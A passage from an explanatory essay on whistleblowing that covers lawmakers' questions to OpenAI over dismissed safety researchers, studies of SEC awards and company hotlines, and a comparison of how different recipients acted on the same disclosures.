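On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the lawmakers sent 11 sets of questions with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

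The lawmakers opened by expressing concern that OpenAI had fired "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with an outside group. That description favored one side in the dispute over why the company dismissed them. The lawmakers' questions were fairer, because OpenAI could answer them without accepting the description, and its answers would give the researchers an allegation they could respond to.

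The lawmakers also wanted OpenAI to promise that it would not dismiss staff for sharing safety information, and that its pause on the most capable models would last until independent oversight was in place. News outlets had not reported any reply by early December, but that was only three weeks after the deadline, and OpenAI had legal reasons to say little because former employees might sue. But the lawmakers could not make it answer.

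### What larger studies find

Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) compared American enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation with and without a whistleblower, in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*. They combined government records of employees' allegations with several hundred cases brought over more than three decades. When a whistleblower was involved, penalties on companies were about $93 million higher and executives' prison sentences about 27 months longer. Regulators also began proceedings sooner. The researchers tried to allow for how serious each fraud was, but they could study only frauds that led to enforcement, so their data exclude disclosures that officials ignored.

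*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzes more than a million reports from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for many listed American companies. An increase of one standard deviation in reports, roughly the difference between an average company and a fairly active one, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the next three years. This suggests that an empty hotline shouldn't reassure a director. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so the hotline itself may explain only part of the difference.

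The same researchers found that managers confirmed second-hand reports about 48% more often than first-hand ones. This is probably because many first-hand reports describe a personal dispute with no other witness, whereas people may pass on a colleague's story only if it sounds serious. The finding is a good reason not to dismiss hearsay, but it doesn't overturn the usual advice to report what you saw yourself.

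NAVEX's annual figures show that companies confirm around half of the reports from named employees and somewhat more than a third of the anonymous ones. Some of the gap probably exists because investigators can easily ask a named person follow-up questions. Companies decide what counts as confirmed, so the figures may reflect their willingness to find fault as much as the truth of the reports. Even so, a recipient who ignored every anonymous report would miss many real problems.

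The SEC's award figures are a poor guide to how a new disclosure will fare. The agency awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 and just over $60 million to 48 people in 2025, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*. One award of about $98 million, shared by two people, accounts for much of the difference. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. By the end of the year, however, it had made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

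Awards rose that year while enforcement fell. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions, and Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* puts the drop from the year before at 22%. Awards come after a case has ended, often years after the tip, so they reflect how the SEC treated older disclosures. The falling number of cases is more relevant to someone filing today. A tip can help investigators without earning an award, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

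### Did the details make the difference?

Serious wrongdoing tends to leave more records, and recipients may act because it is serious, so the Haugen and Jones cases don't establish that specific disclosures get results. Suppose, as an invented example, that insiders report 100 serious problems and 900 minor ones, and have documents for 80% of the serious problems and 20% of the minor ones. Recipients act on 60% of the serious problems and 5% of the minor ones, whether or not there are documents. They would then act on about 22% of the documented reports and 6% of the undocumented ones, even though the documents had no effect on their decisions.

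Insiders would then have documents in 260 cases, and recipients would act on 57 (22%) of them. They would act on 48 (6%) of the other 740. Documented disclosures would succeed more than three times as often even though nobody had paid attention to the documents.

Famous cases also give a skewed picture, because people write about disclosures that drew attention, as Haugen's did. An engineer whose manager ignored a careful memo won't appear among them. General warnings also sometimes get a quick response. Senators responded to Jacob Coxon's within two days.

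A fairer comparison is between disclosures of the same, or nearly the same, evidence to different recipients. Because these disclosures are about equally specific, a difference in the result must come largely from something other than specificity.

| Evidence | Recipient | First visible result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's concerns about Designer | Microsoft managers | They kept it on sale | 3 months |
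| Jones's examples from Designer | CNBC and its audience | Microsoft blocked several prompts | 2 days |
| Haugen's research on teenagers | The Wall Street Journal and its readers | Facebook paused Instagram for children | 13 days |
| Haugen's research on teenagers | State attorneys general | A lawsuit | About 25 months |
| Haugen's complaints about misled investors | SEC | No announced case by the end of 2024 | More than 3 years |
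| OpenAI's agreements | SEC | No announced case by the end of 2025 | About 18 months |
| OpenAI's agreements | Five senators | A written answer from OpenAI | About 10 days |

Publicity produced the quickest results, but they were all steps a company could easily take and later reverse. The states took two years to bring a case against Meta, but a court can order the company to change its products. Jones's managers could have withdrawn Designer on any day of those three months and chose not to, so a recipient needs both the power and a reason to act. An insider with a good disclosure will therefore probably achieve more by getting it to a second recipient than by improving it further.

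The details changed what recipients could do. The Oversight Board could identify a misleading statement by Facebook because Haugen had supplied documents that contradicted it. CNBC's reporters could repeat Jones's tests, and an SEC lawyer could compare OpenAI's contracts with a rule. None of them could have done this with only a general statement of concern. Specific facts therefore look close to necessary for an investigation, but they are clearly not sufficient to make anyone start or finish one.

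A company with a busy hotline could test how much the details matter. For a year, it could ask a random half of the people filing reports two extra questions: "Which record would confirm this?" and "What would show that you are mistaken?" The problems reported by the two groups would be equally serious on average. If investigators confirmed more reports from the people who were asked the questions, or decided those reports sooner, the company would know that the questions had helped.
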